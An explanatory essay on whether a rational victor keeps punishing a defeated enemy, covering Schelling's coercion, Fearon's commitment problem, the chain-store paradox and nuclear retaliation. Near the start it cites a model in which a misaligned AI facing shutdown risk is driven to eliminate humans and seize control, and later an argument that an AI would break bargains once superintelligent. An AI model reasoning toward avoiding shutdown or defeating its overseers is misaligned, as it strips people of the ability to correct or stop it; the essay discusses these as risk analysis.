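# Would a rational victor keep punishing its enemies after a war ends?

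## Why punishment should stop when a war is settled

Punishment in war is harm that one side does to another beyond what it needs to beat an army or hold ground. Armies have burned villages, blockaded cities and killed captives, sometimes to force a surrender and sometimes well after one. Punishment is instrumental when a side inflicts it to bring about a later effect, such as obedience or deterrence, and it is retribution when a side inflicts it because of what the target did, whatever the effect. A single reprisal can have both motives.

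Economists and political scientists often model war as a series of choices by rational agents, and these models suggest that victors will stop hurting an enemy that has already lost. "Rational" here means only that an agent picks the action it expects to bring it the most of what it wants, even if what it wants is vile.

The question applies to AI because some researchers expect that misaligned systems, whose goals conflict with human ones, could one day fight humans for control. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) treats that fight as a matter of costs and benefits. In its model, a far-sighted system that faces even a 1% chance of shutdown at each step has a strong incentive to eliminate the threat. If this kind of calculation determines whether the fighting starts, it may also determine how the victor treats the losers afterwards.

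Set out in steps, the argument for stopping is short.

1. Punishing an enemy costs the punisher something.
2. What the punisher gets in return is a change in the enemy's behaviour.
3. Once the war is settled, no behaviour is left for punishment to change.
4. A rational agent does not pay for something that brings it nothing.
5. So a rational agent stops punishing when the war is settled.

Two of the premises are unlikely to be disputed. Punishment uses resources, since even a one-sided massacre takes soldiers' time, and a rational victor, almost by definition, avoids spending them for nothing. The other two premises are more doubtful. Changed behaviour may not be the only benefit of punishment. The third premise is true only if "settled" means that the loser has no further decision about the war that more harm could change, and a signed surrender may fall well short of that.

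### Coercion and brute force

The classic source for the second premise is *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966) by Thomas Schelling, an American economist who wrote on nuclear strategy. The chapter distinguishes brute force from coercion. An army uses brute force when it takes or holds what it wants, whatever the enemy would prefer. It uses coercion when it tries to make someone act as it wants by threatening or inflicting harm that it will stop if they comply. Brute force can hold back a flood as well as an army, but coercion works only on a victim who can suffer or has something to lose.

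Thomas Schelling wrote that inflicting pain "gains nothing and saves nothing directly". Unless the motive is sport or revenge, its only purpose must be to influence what somebody does.

The same act can be brute force or coercion, depending on its purpose. In Schelling's example, when Americans hunted down the Comanches to exterminate them, that was brute force, and when they raided Comanche villages to make them behave, that was coercion, though the victims might have noticed little difference. Prison can also be either. If the aim is to confine criminals, it succeeds by locking up many of them, but if the aim is to deter crime, it succeeds when very few people have to be locked up.

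Coercion, unlike brute force, works only if the victim knows what the coercer wants and believes that doing it will end the pain. If he will be killed whatever he does, he has no reason to comply. In *The Art of Commitment*, the book's next chapter, Schelling wrote that "One more step and I shoot" deters only when the listener also hears "And if you stop I won't". He coined the word "compellence" for threats meant to make an enemy do something rather than refrain from something, and observed that compellence often requires the coercer to start the punishment and keep it up "until the other acts". Ending the punishment once the enemy complies is therefore part of how compellence works. This is also why governments that want rebels to surrender so often have to offer a credible amnesty, and why libraries forgive fines when they want their books back.

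*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, by Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, argues that scholars of international relations concentrated on credible threats and neglected credible assurances, meaning promises of restraint that the target can believe. It argues that a reputation for restraint helps make such promises credible. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the closing chapter of a book by the political scientist Reid Pauly, describes an "assurance dilemma" in which the steps a coercer takes to make its threats more credible and more severe tend to weaken its promise to hold back. Brown University's *The Art of Coercion*, a summary of Pauly's book, reports that strong states succeed at coercion only about a third of the time and that targets often resist because they expect punishment even if they obey. The success rate alone cannot establish that cause, since a target may also resist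 because it doubts the threat or because it values what it would have to give up more than it fears the punishment.

If a victor would gain nothing by hurting the loser after a surrender, the loser can work that out and believe the victor's promise to stop, even without an oath or guarantee. This makes a surrender easier to obtain than it would be for a victor who would profit from hurting the loser afterwards.

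### What else punishment can buy

Schelling's exception for sport and revenge already shows that changed behaviour is not the only possible return. A fuller rule counts everything the punisher might get. A rational agent inflicts another round of harm as long as

change in the target's conduct + effect on the audience + incapacitation + extraction + taste for retribution

is greater than

cost of inflicting the harm + production lost.

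Each term stands for a value to the punisher, on one common scale, of one more round.

Coercion aims to change the target's conduct. The punisher's gain is how much the harm raises the probability that the target makes some decision, multiplied by what that decision is worth to the punisher.

The audience consists of third parties who see how the victor treats the defeated and may change their own behaviour in response. Schelling took an example from Xenophon, the Greek soldier and historian, who served under a Persian leader in Asia Minor. The Persian burned a group of villages to terrify other tribes that had not yet submitted. How the owners of the burned houses responded mattered little to that purpose. Schelling saw the same principle in 1956, when the Soviet Union crushed Budapest and thereby intimidated Poland and other neighbours, more than ten years after its military victory in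 the region. Game theorists have modelled when such a reputation is worth maintaining, starting with the case of a chain of shops that fights off competitors.

Incapacitation means removing an enemy's ability to fight again, by killing, imprisoning, disarming or guarding them. In the account that Schelling used, the young Genghis Khan followed a Mongol creed that the defeated could never become the victors' friends, so they had to die for the victors' safety. Killing them was brute force, and it did not depend on how they felt. Later the Khan found that live captives were more useful, and drove them ahead of his army so that they would be the first victims if anyone resisted.

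Extraction is taking money, goods or labour from the defeated. The ancient armies in Schelling's chapter killed the men and sold the women and children into slavery, which brought in income. But extraction often conflicts with the other gains, because killing people and ruining farms reduces the tribute and grain the victor can collect.

The last gain from punishment is satisfying a taste for retribution. If an agent wants the guilty to suffer, their suffering is a benefit to it, and it can rationally give up other things to bring that suffering about. Schelling called revenge one of the few satisfactions that soldiers can savour amid the excitement and fatigue of war, and he cited the slaughter after the Crusaders captured Jerusalem in 1099. Spite is similar but needs no past offence. It is a preference for frustrating what others want, for its own sake and at least under some conditions.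 Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* describes how spite makes conflict more attractive. A spiteful agent minds less when a conflict destroys resources on both sides, and it enjoys winning more because the loser ends up with less.

On the other side of the inequality, the cost of inflicting harm covers ammunition, guards, soldiers' lives and any resistance that the harm provokes. Production lost is whatever the target would have made or done that the punisher could have used. During a war this loss may be close to zero, or the harm may even benefit the punisher, because the enemy's factories supply the enemy's army. After a victory the loss can become serious. *The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev, 2006) illustrates this with a mathematical model of war as a series of battles. Two players dispute a prize, each with a stock of resources, and every battle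 destroys part of both stocks. When one player collapses, the survivor takes the prize and whatever the loser has left, so any further destruction of the loser's property reduces what the victor owns.

Suppose an attacker loses 3 units of value by carrying out a round of bombing and gains 50 if the enemy surrenders. If the round raises the chance of surrender by 10 percentage points, its expected gain is 0.10 × 50 = 5, which exceeds the loss by 2. The attacker would break even if the round raised the chance by only 6 points. Once the enemy has surrendered, another round can't make surrender any more likely, so the attacker would lose 3 and gain nothing.

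Bombing can benefit the victor again if others are watching. A neighbouring province might be considering a revolt that would mean a loss of 50 for the victor, and seeing one more town bombed would make that revolt 8 percentage points less likely. This reduces the victor's expected loss by 4, which gives the bombing a net gain of 1, even though the people being bombed have no decision left for it to influence. If the town would otherwise have paid 2 in taxes, the bombing results in a net loss of 1.

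Settlement removes only one of the five gains from punishment. The other four can remain, and the argument for stopping works only if they are together worth less than the resources spent on the harm and the production it destroys. Its second premise should be that changed behaviour is the only gain from punishment large enough to matter. That is a factual claim about a particular victor and loser, and it can be false.

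Schelling thought that in one case a victor plainly held back because it had nothing to gain from further punishment. By August 1945 Japan was defenceless, and he judged that the United States could have exterminated its population without nuclear weapons, by bombing, blockade, invasion and the deliberate spread of disease. It did not do so because, he wrote, "We had no reason". But he added that even with a reason the Americans would have lacked the persistence, once victory had dissipated the fury of war. Their cooling anger would explain the restraint just as well as the lack of any gain does. A victor whose anger did not cool, or who was never angry, would be a better test of whether having nothing to gain is enough to stop the punishment.

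### Keeping a threat and carrying it out

A victor can stop hurting the loser and still threaten it, which takes far fewer resources. Schelling argued that the power to hurt is most successful when held in reserve, and that an occupation can be quiet because of it. Denmark came through the Second World War nearly unharmed by European standards, but in his view the threat of violence made the Danes submit. He described surrender as an exchange in which the loser makes concessions and the victor forgoes further harm, much as a kidnapper returns a victim unhurt for a ransom.

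An occupier might threaten to punish anyone who hides weapons, at a cost to itself of 3 units per person punished. If one person out of fifty defies the order, carrying out the threat costs 3 units, plus the upkeep of a garrison that can find the weapons. Punishing all fifty would cost 150 units and produce less obedience, because people who are punished whether or not they obey have lost their reason to obey.

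Rational victors should therefore stop hurting people who comply, but they may well keep the means of hurting people who do not. An occupier that punishes someone for breaking its rules is usually still trying to influence decisions, including those of everyone else under its rule, and the argument for stopping does not rule out such punishment. It is harder to say whether an agent should carry out a threat that has already failed, when nobody is left to influence. Nuclear deterrence raises this problem most clearly.

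### When a war is really settled

The remaining premise is that the loser has no more decisions to make once a war is settled. But a loser that has stopped fighting may still be able to start again in ten years, and a victor who expects this has reasons to act that it wouldn't have if the enemy could never fight again. The standard analysis, political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), starts from the fact that war destroys things. Unless states enjoy fighting for its own sake, both would do better to agree on the final outcome at once and avoid the destruction, so a theory of rational war has to explain why they cannot reach that agreement.

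One of his answers is the commitment problem. People don't believe a promise or threat when its maker will later gain by going back on it, and a bargain that both sides prefer to war can fail for that reason alone. His simplest illustration has two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. With no sheriff in town, neither can credibly promise not to, even though both understand the situation perfectly.

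The version most relevant to victors concerns a shift in power. Fearon was describing a declining state that faces a rising one, and a victor that faces a recovering enemy is in much the same position. Suppose the two divide a stake worth 1 every year, and each values next year's share at nine-tenths of this year's. The loser would win a new war with probability 0.3 today and 0.7 once it has recovered, and a new war would do the victor damage worth 2. In Fearon's model, the recovered loser demands as much as it can get without provoking a war, which with these numbers is 0.9 of the stake every year. The best it can offer today is to give up the whole stake for one year. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.9 to the victor, made up of 1 this year and 0.9 for its share of all later years. Attacking now is worth 5, because the victor has a 0.7 chance of winning the whole stake permanently, which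 would be worth 10, and suffers damage worth 2.

The general condition for such an attack is

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the recovering side's chances of winning now and later, c is the other side's cost of war, and δ is the weight on next year's share (0.9 in the example). The loser would gladly promise to stay modest. It cannot bind its future self, and the victor knows this. Fearon stressed that the declining side need not expect an invasion. What it fears is the peace it will have to accept once its rival is strong.

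After the fighting ends, a victor in this position still has a reason to incapacitate the loser. Making the loser suffer doesn't solve the victor's problem if the loser's future chance of winning stays at 0.7. Disarmament that holds the chance at 0.3 does solve it, because the left side of the inequality then falls below zero. The loser may even consent to disarm. Fearon noted that a rising state can have an incentive to limit its own new strength, because doing so may prevent an attack.

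Powell (2006) argued that the different commitment problems in Fearon's paper share one basic mechanism, so the case of a recovering enemy is less special than it may seem. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, a page in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies similar reasoning to bargains between humans and a young AI. It argues that the AI would have no reason to honour these bargains once it became a superintelligence.

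Leventoğlu and Slantchev counted 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991 and found that 67 of them, or 64%, ended short of total military victory, with both sides agreeing to stop while they could still have fought. So in most wars, the third premise does not hold when the fighting ends. This finding is also a puzzle for Fearon's account, because if a commitment problem caused a war, something must have removed it before the two sides could make peace, and usually neither side had eliminated the other. In their model, fighting can remove the problem by destroying so much that there is less left to gain by continuing, and each side can then credibly threaten to make a surprise attack too damaging to the attacker to be worth trying. Such a peace depends on both sides maintaining their threats. It also gives the stronger side a practical reason to leave the weaker one alone, because an enemy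 that can still fight has little reason to keep the peace if it will suffer either way.

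## Punishing one rival to deter the next: the chain-store game

A victor may punish one enemy to deter others. Similarly, a firm may sell at a loss for a while to ruin a newcomer to its market and frighten off the next one. In *The Chain Store Paradox* (1978), the German economist Reinhard Selten turned this problem into a small game in which punishing the newcomer is irrational. He warned that the shops were only a convenient story, not a model of a real situation.

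### Selten's twenty towns

A chain store has one branch in each of twenty towns, and each town has one possible competitor. The competitors decide in order. Competitor 1 opens a shop in town 1 or stays out, then competitor 2 decides about town 2, and so on, and everyone sees what has happened so far. When a competitor opens a shop, the chain either shares the market or fights a price war in that town. Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, gives these payoffs for each town:

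| Competitor's choice | Chain's response | Competitor gets | Chain gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays out | None needed | 1 | 5 |
| Opens a shop | Shares the market | 2 | 2 |
| Opens a shop | Fights a price war | 0 | 0 |

The chain wants to earn as much as possible across all twenty towns. It would earn 100 if every competitor stayed out, and 40 if every competitor opened a shop and the chain shared every market.

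Each competitor decides only once, and the chain responds after that decision. A price war costs the chain 2 and cannot change what the competitor has already done. The chain could recover that cost only through the price war's effect on later competitors.

At first sight, a chain could easily earn more by fighting early rivals than by sharing its markets. Trockel (1986), in *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited*, imagined a chain that fights the first seven competitors and earns nothing in those towns. If this keeps the next nine out, the chain has earned 45 by town 16, already more than the 40 it would get by sharing all twenty markets.

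The case against fighting starts in town 20, the last town. A price war there would cost the chain 2 and gain it nothing, because there is no later competitor to deter. The chain will share, and competitor 20, who can work this out, will open a shop. In town 19, the chain's only reason to fight would be to scare competitor 20, who is going to open a shop anyway. So the chain shares in town 19 too, and competitor 19 opens a shop. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, back to town 1. All twenty competitors open shops, the chain never fights, and it earns 40.

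Game theorists call this method backward induction. It extends the argument for stopping punishment after a war, because once punishment has no purpose in the last town, it loses its purpose in the town before it.

*Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) points out that a competitor who follows this logic expects the chain to share the market even if it has fought every competitor so far, so competitor 20 would still expect sharing after nineteen price wars in a row.

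Selten accepted the logic but still found the result hard to believe. In a passage quoted in *A Resolution of the Centipede Paradox* (Kaneko and Ishikawa, 2023), he wrote that he would choose deterrence himself if he played the chain store, and that most people seemed to share this inclination. He reported that mathematically trained people saw that the induction was valid, but "they refuse to accept it as a guide to practical behavior". He concluded that explaining the paradox required a theory of limited rationality, in which someone can understand the rational solution and still not act on it.

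Rosenthal questioned the induction. It works only if every player is certain how all later players will choose, and he thought nobody should be that certain about other people. If competitor 20 thinks the chain will probably share but might not, opening a shop is worth a little less to that competitor. Rosenthal argued that small doubts like this can build up as one works back from the last town, until most competitors stay out.

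### A small chance that the chain likes fighting

In 1982 two articles in the same issue of the *Journal of Economic Theory* added such doubts to the game. In Kreps and Wilson's *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982), the competitors do not know which type of chain they face. It is probably an ordinary chain, which loses by fighting a price war, but with a small probability p it is a tough one, which would rather fight than share the market, perhaps because it enjoys being tough. The chain knows its own type, and the competitors revise their estimate of p as they watch what it does.

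A tough chain always fights, so a chain that shares even once reveals that it is ordinary. Selten's induction then applies to the remaining towns, and every later competitor opens a shop. An ordinary chain can therefore lose a lot by sharing early, and may do better to fight as a tough chain would.

Kreps and Wilson worked out how long the imitation is worthwhile. On their payoff scale, a competitor gets 0 if it stays out, b if it opens a shop and the chain shares, and b − 1 if it opens a shop and the chain fights, where b is between 0 and 1. An ordinary chain gets 0 if it shares, −1 if it fights, and a if the competitor stays out, where a is more than 1. Selten's payoffs fit this scale with b = 0.5 and a = 1.5.

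If f is the chance that the chain will fight, opening a shop is worth

b(1 − f) + (b − 1)f = b − f

so a competitor stays out when f is greater than b. In the last town only a tough chain fights, which makes f equal to p. The last competitor therefore stays out only if p is greater than b.

With two towns left, an ordinary chain might fight to scare off the last competitor. Suppose p is below b. If an ordinary chain always fought here, the last competitor would learn nothing from a fight and would open a shop anyway. If an ordinary chain never fought here, a fight would prove that the chain was tough, so an ordinary chain would want to fight after all. In equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing strategy, an ordinary chain fights just often enough for a fight to raise the competitors' estimate to b, the level at which the last competitor is undecided about opening a shop.

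Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the estimate after a fight p/f. Setting this equal to b gives f = p/b. The competitor with two towns left stays out when f is greater than b, which now means when p is greater than b². With three towns left, a fight has to raise the estimate only to b², and the competitor stays out when p is greater than b³. In general, with n towns left including the current one, the competitor stays out when

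p > bⁿ

If b = 0.5 and there is a 1% chance that the chain is tough, competitors stay out as long as seven or more towns remain, because 0.5⁷ (about 0.008) is below 0.01 and 0.5⁶ (about 0.016) is above it. The table applies the formula to the last eight towns, assuming that nobody has yet opened a shop and the estimate is still 1%.

| Towns left | Estimate needed to deter the competitor | Chance of a price war if the competitor opens a shop |
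|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4% | 100% |
| 7 | 0.8% | 64% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 32% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 16% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 8% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 4% |
| 2 | 25% | 2% |
| 1 | 50% | 1% |

In a game of twenty towns, the first fourteen competitors stay out and the fifteenth opens a shop. If the chain shares the market, all five later competitors open shops too. If it fights, the estimate rises from 1% to about 3%, and the next competitor stays out with probability two-thirds. For an ordinary chain, that chance of keeping the next competitor out is just enough to make up for the price war.

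An ordinary chain becomes less willing to fight as the end approaches, because each fight protects fewer future markets. In the last town it never fights, whatever it has done before, so the 1% chance of a price war there is the chance that the chain is tough.

In Selten's units, an ordinary chain can expect to earn 82 in this game, with 5 from each of the first fourteen towns and an average of 2 from each of the last six. That is more than twice the 40 it would earn if everyone knew it was ordinary. When more towns remain, even less doubt can be enough to deter competitors. Kreps and Wilson noted that a one-in-a-thousand chance that the chain is tough deters them while more than ten towns are left.

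But the chain fights nobody in the first fourteen towns, because nobody tests it. So this version does more to explain why a threat works than why anyone carries it out. Milgrom and Roberts let competitors differ, so that some find a market lucrative enough to enter even if a price war is certain. The chain fights these early entrants to discourage the others. Kreps and Wilson also considered a chain that knows as little about its competitors as they know about it. If all the competitors are alike and each moves once, an ordinary chain will quite often fight the first few. If it faces the same competitor repeatedly, both have a reputation to protect, and each may keep taking losses in the hope that the other will give up. A victor whose enemy may rebel several times is in much the same situation.

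Milgrom and Roberts cited some evidence of such price wars in business. Early twentieth-century government studies in the United States and Britain found that shipping companies had used "fighting ships" to undercut newcomers. But Milgrom and Roberts admitted it was hard to tell whether the companies had done this to deter future entrants.

Trockel accepted that incomplete information was often realistic but did not think it solved Selten's original puzzle, in which everyone knows everyone's payoffs. In his version, the chain chooses its response before it learns whether the competitor has opened a shop. There can then be an equilibrium in which the competitor stays out and the chain chooses to fight, even though nobody doubts the chain's payoffs, and past fights help the players settle on it.

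Kreps and Wilson themselves suspected a more damaging problem, that a theorist could make a game of this kind produce almost any result by choosing the right small doubt. They noted that game theory could not determine which doubt to choose. Their model therefore shows that concern for reputation can make punishment rational, but to tell whether it does so in a particular war, one has to know what the onlookers actually suspect about the victor.

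The victor must also care enough about the future. In Kreps and Wilson's model, an ordinary chain gives way to the first newcomer if it values the next town's profit at less than 1/(a + 1) of the current town's. With Selten's payoffs, that fraction is 0.4. A ruler who expects to lose power within a year may therefore gain little from a fearsome reputation, however many potential rebels there are.

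### Punishment when there is no last round

Backward induction needs a last round to start from, and states rarely know when their dealings with each other will end. Milgrom and Roberts showed that a chain facing an endless line of competitors can credibly threaten to fight even if they all know its type. They also found many other equilibria in the same game.

The economist Dilip Abreu studied how punishment can sustain cooperation in endlessly repeated games. One of his solutions is a short, harsh period of punishment followed by a return to cooperation.

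Suppose two neighbouring states each get 4 a year from peace. A state that raids a peaceful neighbour gets 7 that year and leaves the neighbour with 0. Both states value a payoff next year at nine-tenths of the same payoff this year. Both know that any raid will lead to one year of all-out war, worth −3 to each, and then to peace. A raid gains 3 at once but replaces next year's 4 with −3, a loss of 7 that is worth 0.9 × 7 = 6.3 today, so neither state raids.

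The victim of a raid also needs a reason to fight, since it could hold back its army and get 0 that year instead of −3. Abreu's solution treats refusing to fight as a new offence that restarts the punishment. A state that holds back gains 3 this year but loses 6.3 through another year of war, so both states fight for one year and then stop. This works only because peace follows. If the war were going to last forever anyway, restarting it would leave neither state worse off.

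The economists Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin objected in 1989 that the two sides would rather renegotiate. After a raid, each state would be better off by 7 this year if they skipped the war and returned to peace. If they can talk, they may well agree to do this, and a state that expects such an agreement will raid.

Farrell and Maskin looked for renegotiation-proof equilibria, which avoid this problem. Roughly, in such an equilibrium the two sides never reach a point where both would prefer to switch to another part of the same plan. This rules out punishments that leave both sides worse off, but it can allow punishments that benefit the punisher.

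In the example, the raider could refrain from raiding for a year while its victim raids it in return. The victim would get 7 that year and would not want to return to peace early. The raider would get 0 instead of 4, a loss worth 3.6 today, which is more than the 3 it gained from its raid. It would also accept the punishment if resisting brought it only 1 and extended the punishment by another year. Such a punishment resembles reparations, and the victim carries it out for what it can take from the raider.

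Political scientists and economists have built similar models of war. *The Power to Hurt* (2003), by Branislav Slantchev, models states that know everything about each other and gain nothing directly from fighting. They may still fight for a time, because each expects a much worse settlement if it gives in too soon. A state's declining ability to hurt its enemy becomes a major reason to stop.

Yared (2008), in *A Dynamic Theory of Concessions and War*, asked why some countries fight short wars and then make peace, while others fight until one side is annihilated. India and Pakistan, for example, fought three short wars after independence, lasting 169, 50 and 15 days. In Yared's model, an aggressive country wants concessions from a weaker one, such as action against terrorists on its territory. In each period, the aggressive country either takes what it wants by war or keeps the peace and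 waits for the weaker country to make the concessions. Sometimes the weaker government cannot make them, perhaps because of opposition at home, and the aggressive country cannot tell whether it was unable or unwilling.

Suppose war is worth 1 to the aggressive country and −6 to the weaker one in each period. A concession transfers 3 from the weaker country to the aggressive one, and the weaker country can make it 80% of the time. Peace with concessions is then worth 2.4 on average to the aggressive country and −2.4 to the weaker one, so both prefer it to war. If they met only once, the weaker country would concede nothing after the aggressive country had chosen peace, and the aggressive country would expect this and go to war. When they meet repeatedly, the prospect of a later war can make the weaker country concede.

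Yared found that some wars have to happen for this threat to work. Without them, the weaker country could always claim that it was unable to deliver. The aggressive country responds to the first failures by asking for more. If concessions keep failing, its demands become so large that only the threat of war can enforce them, and the next failure leads to a temporary war. Afterwards the aggressive country forgives the weaker one and tries peace again, because it may have attacked a government that was never able to comply. Both countries know that each war is wasteful once a concession has failed, but if they could call it off then, the weaker country would lose its reason to concede.

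The cycle of war and forgiveness can go on indefinitely only if both countries are patient, war does enough harm and conceding does little enough. Otherwise the countries end up in permanent war, because no milder punishment gives the weaker country enough reason to concede.

Permanent war is consistent with the argument for stopping because Yared assumed that war gives the aggressive country more than peace without concessions does. In the numerical example, the permanent war is extraction, since the aggressive country takes 1 by force in every period. If it lost more than it took in each period of fighting, it would do better to stop, even if the weaker country never conceded anything again. The temporary wars are coercion. The weaker country has a new decision to make in every period, so the conflict is never settled in the sense that the argument requires.

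### When reputation can justify punishing the defeated

Suppose a victor has just put down a revolt in one province and can either execute the captured rebels or send them home. The rebels can never fight again, even if released. Reputation can justify the executions only if there are future opponents, perhaps in other provinces, who could still decide to revolt.

Punishment can deter later opponents only if they can observe it. In both 1982 models, every competitor sees how the chain treated the earlier ones. Secret executions cannot deter anyone, so secrecy suggests some other motive.

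The opponents must also be unsure what type of victor they face. If they all knew that it disliked executions, and all knew that the others knew this, they would learn nothing about future executions from past ones. Such complete certainty is probably rare. Kreps and Wilson credit Paul Milgrom with the point that a reputation can survive even if every opponent knows the truth, as long as they are unsure whether the others know it.

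The executions need not make the victor look tougher than before. When everyone expects a chain to fight, fighting leaves the competitors' estimate of the probability that it is tough unchanged, but sharing the market lowers that estimate to zero. The victor may therefore execute the rebels only to avoid looking weak. A victor with a harsh reputation can lose a lot by showing mercy, even if one more execution would not frighten anyone further.

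This deterrence argument gives the victor no reason to harm people who stayed loyal. Rebels who surrendered in return for a promise of safety are a harder case, because executing them could deter the next revolt but would also make any later promise of mercy less believable.

A victor also has less reason to execute enemies as possible opponents become fewer. A victor with twenty restless provinces may gain a good deal by making an example of one. A victor that has already defeated everyone who could ever oppose it is like the chain in the last town. With no later rival to deter, only the type that prefers fighting still fights.

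## Nuclear retaliation after deterrence has failed

Like the chain store in its last town, a government that has just lost its cities to a nuclear attack may have no later rival to deter. But it threatened to retaliate while it still had something to defend, and that threat may have kept the peace until the attack.

Suppose a state's enemy has a 20% chance of attacking if the state makes no threat, and a 1% chance if the enemy expects retaliation. An attack would do the state 100 units of harm. Retaliating would bring the state no benefit and do it 10 more units of harm, perhaps because fallout would drift back and the world economy would take longer to recover.

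| Policy | Chance of attack | Loss if the attack comes | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 20% | 100 | 20 |
| A threat the state would carry out | 1% | 110 | 1.1 |
| A bluff the enemy believes | 1% | 100 | 1 |

Before any attack, the threat is well worth making. Even if it lowered the chance of attack only to 18%, the state's expected loss would be 0.18 × 110 = 19.8, which is less than the 20 it expects to lose without the threat. After an attack, the state has already lost the 100 and can only decide whether to lose another 10. If it always does what serves it best from then on, it will not retaliate. An enemy who can work this out will not believe the threat, and the state's expected loss goes back to 20.

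Bluffing appears to have the lowest expected loss, but only while the enemy believes the threat. If a spy or a leak exposed the bluff, the chance of attack would return to 20%. With these numbers, a 0.6% risk of exposure is enough to make bluffing worse than a sincere threat.

Bernard Brodie, one of the first theorists of nuclear deterrence, wrote in 1959 that "the enemy must expect us to be vindictive and irrational if he attacks us" (quoted in Zagare, 2023). In *Double Deterrence*, Zagare objects that a theory built on this idea is inconsistent, since it assumes that states are rational when being deterred but irrational when deterring others.

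### Intending something one should not do

In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, the philosopher Gregory Kavka (1978) turned the difficulty into a puzzle about intentions. He imagined a state that can probably prevent a terrible and unjust attack only by really intending to retaliate, because its enemy would see through a bluff. The intention would very likely work, and retaliation would do little or no more harm than the attack. But once the attack had happened, the state would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate, because retaliating would kill millions of innocent people. Kavka thought that few real situations would fit this description, because a bluff usually has a good chance of working, but that the nuclear balance might.

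Kavka argued that such a state is right to intend to retaliate but would be wrong to do so. Most intentions matter only because they lead to acts. An intention to retaliate also affects what the enemy does, and if it deters the enemy, the state never retaliates. The state can therefore badly want to have the intention without wanting to retaliate at all. His conclusion contradicts a principle he found in Aquinas, Kant and Bentham, that it is wrong to intend to do what one knows to be wrong. The British philosopher Anthony Kenny had used that principle to condemn nuclear deterrence.

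Kavka wrote mainly about morality, but the same puzzle arises for self-interest. In one of his examples, a small country deters a larger one because it is disposed to resist any invasion, even when resistance would be suicidal. Having this disposition serves the country's aims, although resisting an actual invasion would not.

Such an intention can be hard to form, even for someone who wants to have it. Kavka illustrated this in a later puzzle, which the philosopher David Gauthier (1994) retells in *Assure and Threaten*. A rich scholar will put a million dollars into someone's bank account at midnight if he believes this person intends to drink a toxin at eight the next morning. The toxin causes a day of misery but no lasting harm, and the scholar is very good at detecting insincerity. By eight the money has either arrived or not, and drinking the toxin cannot change that. Kavka thought drinking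 it would then be irrational. Anyone who foresees this at midnight will struggle to intend to drink it.

Kavka argued that a rational and moral government cannot form the intention to retaliate just by pledging to, because it knows it will have most reason not to retaliate when the time comes. It would first have to change its values, perhaps through some kind of re-education, until it cared more about retribution than about innocent lives. He called this self-corruption and concluded that it could sometimes be morally right.

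Suppose an army besieging a city threatens to burn it down unless it surrenders by the end of the month. The city holds out, and the army storms it a week after the deadline. Burning it now would cost the army 10 in lost taxes and could not make the city surrender any earlier. If no other city is watching, Kavka's reasoning implies that the threat may well have been rational but that carrying it out would not be, so a general who can still choose should spare the city.

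### Whether a good threat makes retaliation rational

In 1984 Gauthier defended the opposite conclusion, that if it was rational to adopt a policy of retaliation, it is rational to retaliate. *Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh, 1991) reconstructs the core of Gauthier's argument.

1. Intending to retaliate serves the state's aims best, so it is rational to intend it.
2. Nobody can rationally intend to do something irrational.
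3. So it must be rational to retaliate.

MacIntosh remarked that this sounds like inferring that something is true because it would be useful if it were. One could just as well start from the premise that retaliating is irrational and conclude that a rational state cannot intend to retaliate.

Gauthier's argument becomes stronger if rational agents choose dispositions rather than single acts. Such an agent works out which disposition will serve it best and then acts on it without recalculating at every step. In the example, the state compares an expected loss of 1.1 with one of 20, and the 1.1 already includes the small chance of losses from a useless retaliation. If deterrence fails, the state faces a situation it already considered when it chose its policy.

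In *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* (1984), the American philosopher David Lewis admired Gauthier's analysis but rejected his claim that it is inconsistent to accept a policy and reject the actions it requires. Lewis argued that forming the intention to retaliate before an attack and retaliating after it are separate acts with their own consequences, so the state should form the intention but not retaliate. He thought it sad that forming the intention, though right, may cause the state to retaliate wrongly if deterrence fails.

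Lewis also considered a better argument for Gauthier's side. To really intend to retaliate, a state would have to give itself a desire to retaliate, because something must motivate it when the time comes. Retaliation would then satisfy that desire, and so seems rational after all. Lewis replied that this is rational only in a minimal sense, because the desire the state gave itself conflicts with everything else it wants.

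Mark Vorobej criticized Gauthier on his own terms. He argued that a disposition to retaliate is best before a nuclear attack but a disposition to hold fire is best afterward, so even an agent that chooses dispositions should switch. Gauthier could reply that this counts the risk of failure twice. But MacIntosh pointed out that the situation has changed, because the retaliatory disposition could still prevent an attack when the state adopted it and can now only add to the damage.

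MacIntosh nevertheless thought that retaliation could be rational. He held that a state should change its preferences if doing so would better serve its present aims. If it comes to prefer retaliation, it can intend to retaliate and later do so without acting against what it then wants. Retaliation then brings one of the ordinary gains from punishment, because it satisfies the state's new taste for retribution. *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality* (Kroon 1996) considers a stricter conception of rationality, on which no rational agent could have senseless, destructive revenge among its ends. Such revenge is not ruled out if rationality means only getting what one wants.

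Ten years after his original article, Gauthier withdrew much of his defence of retaliation. He now compared threats with assurances, using the example of two farmers who would both gain by helping each other with the harvest. The farmer whose crop ripens first promises to return his neighbour's help, although he is about to sell his farm and move to Florida and would lose nothing by breaking his promise. Gauthier thought it rational for him to keep it, because he would still be better off than if he had made no promise and harvested alone.

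A failed threat does not pass this test. Gauthier's farmer threatens to stop maintaining a shared lane if his neighbour stops contributing. If the neighbour stops anyway and the farmer carries out his threat, the lane is ruined. This is worse for the farmer than maintaining it alone, as he would have done without the threat. Likewise, the state in the nuclear example loses 110 if it retaliates, but without making a threat it could have lost at most 100.

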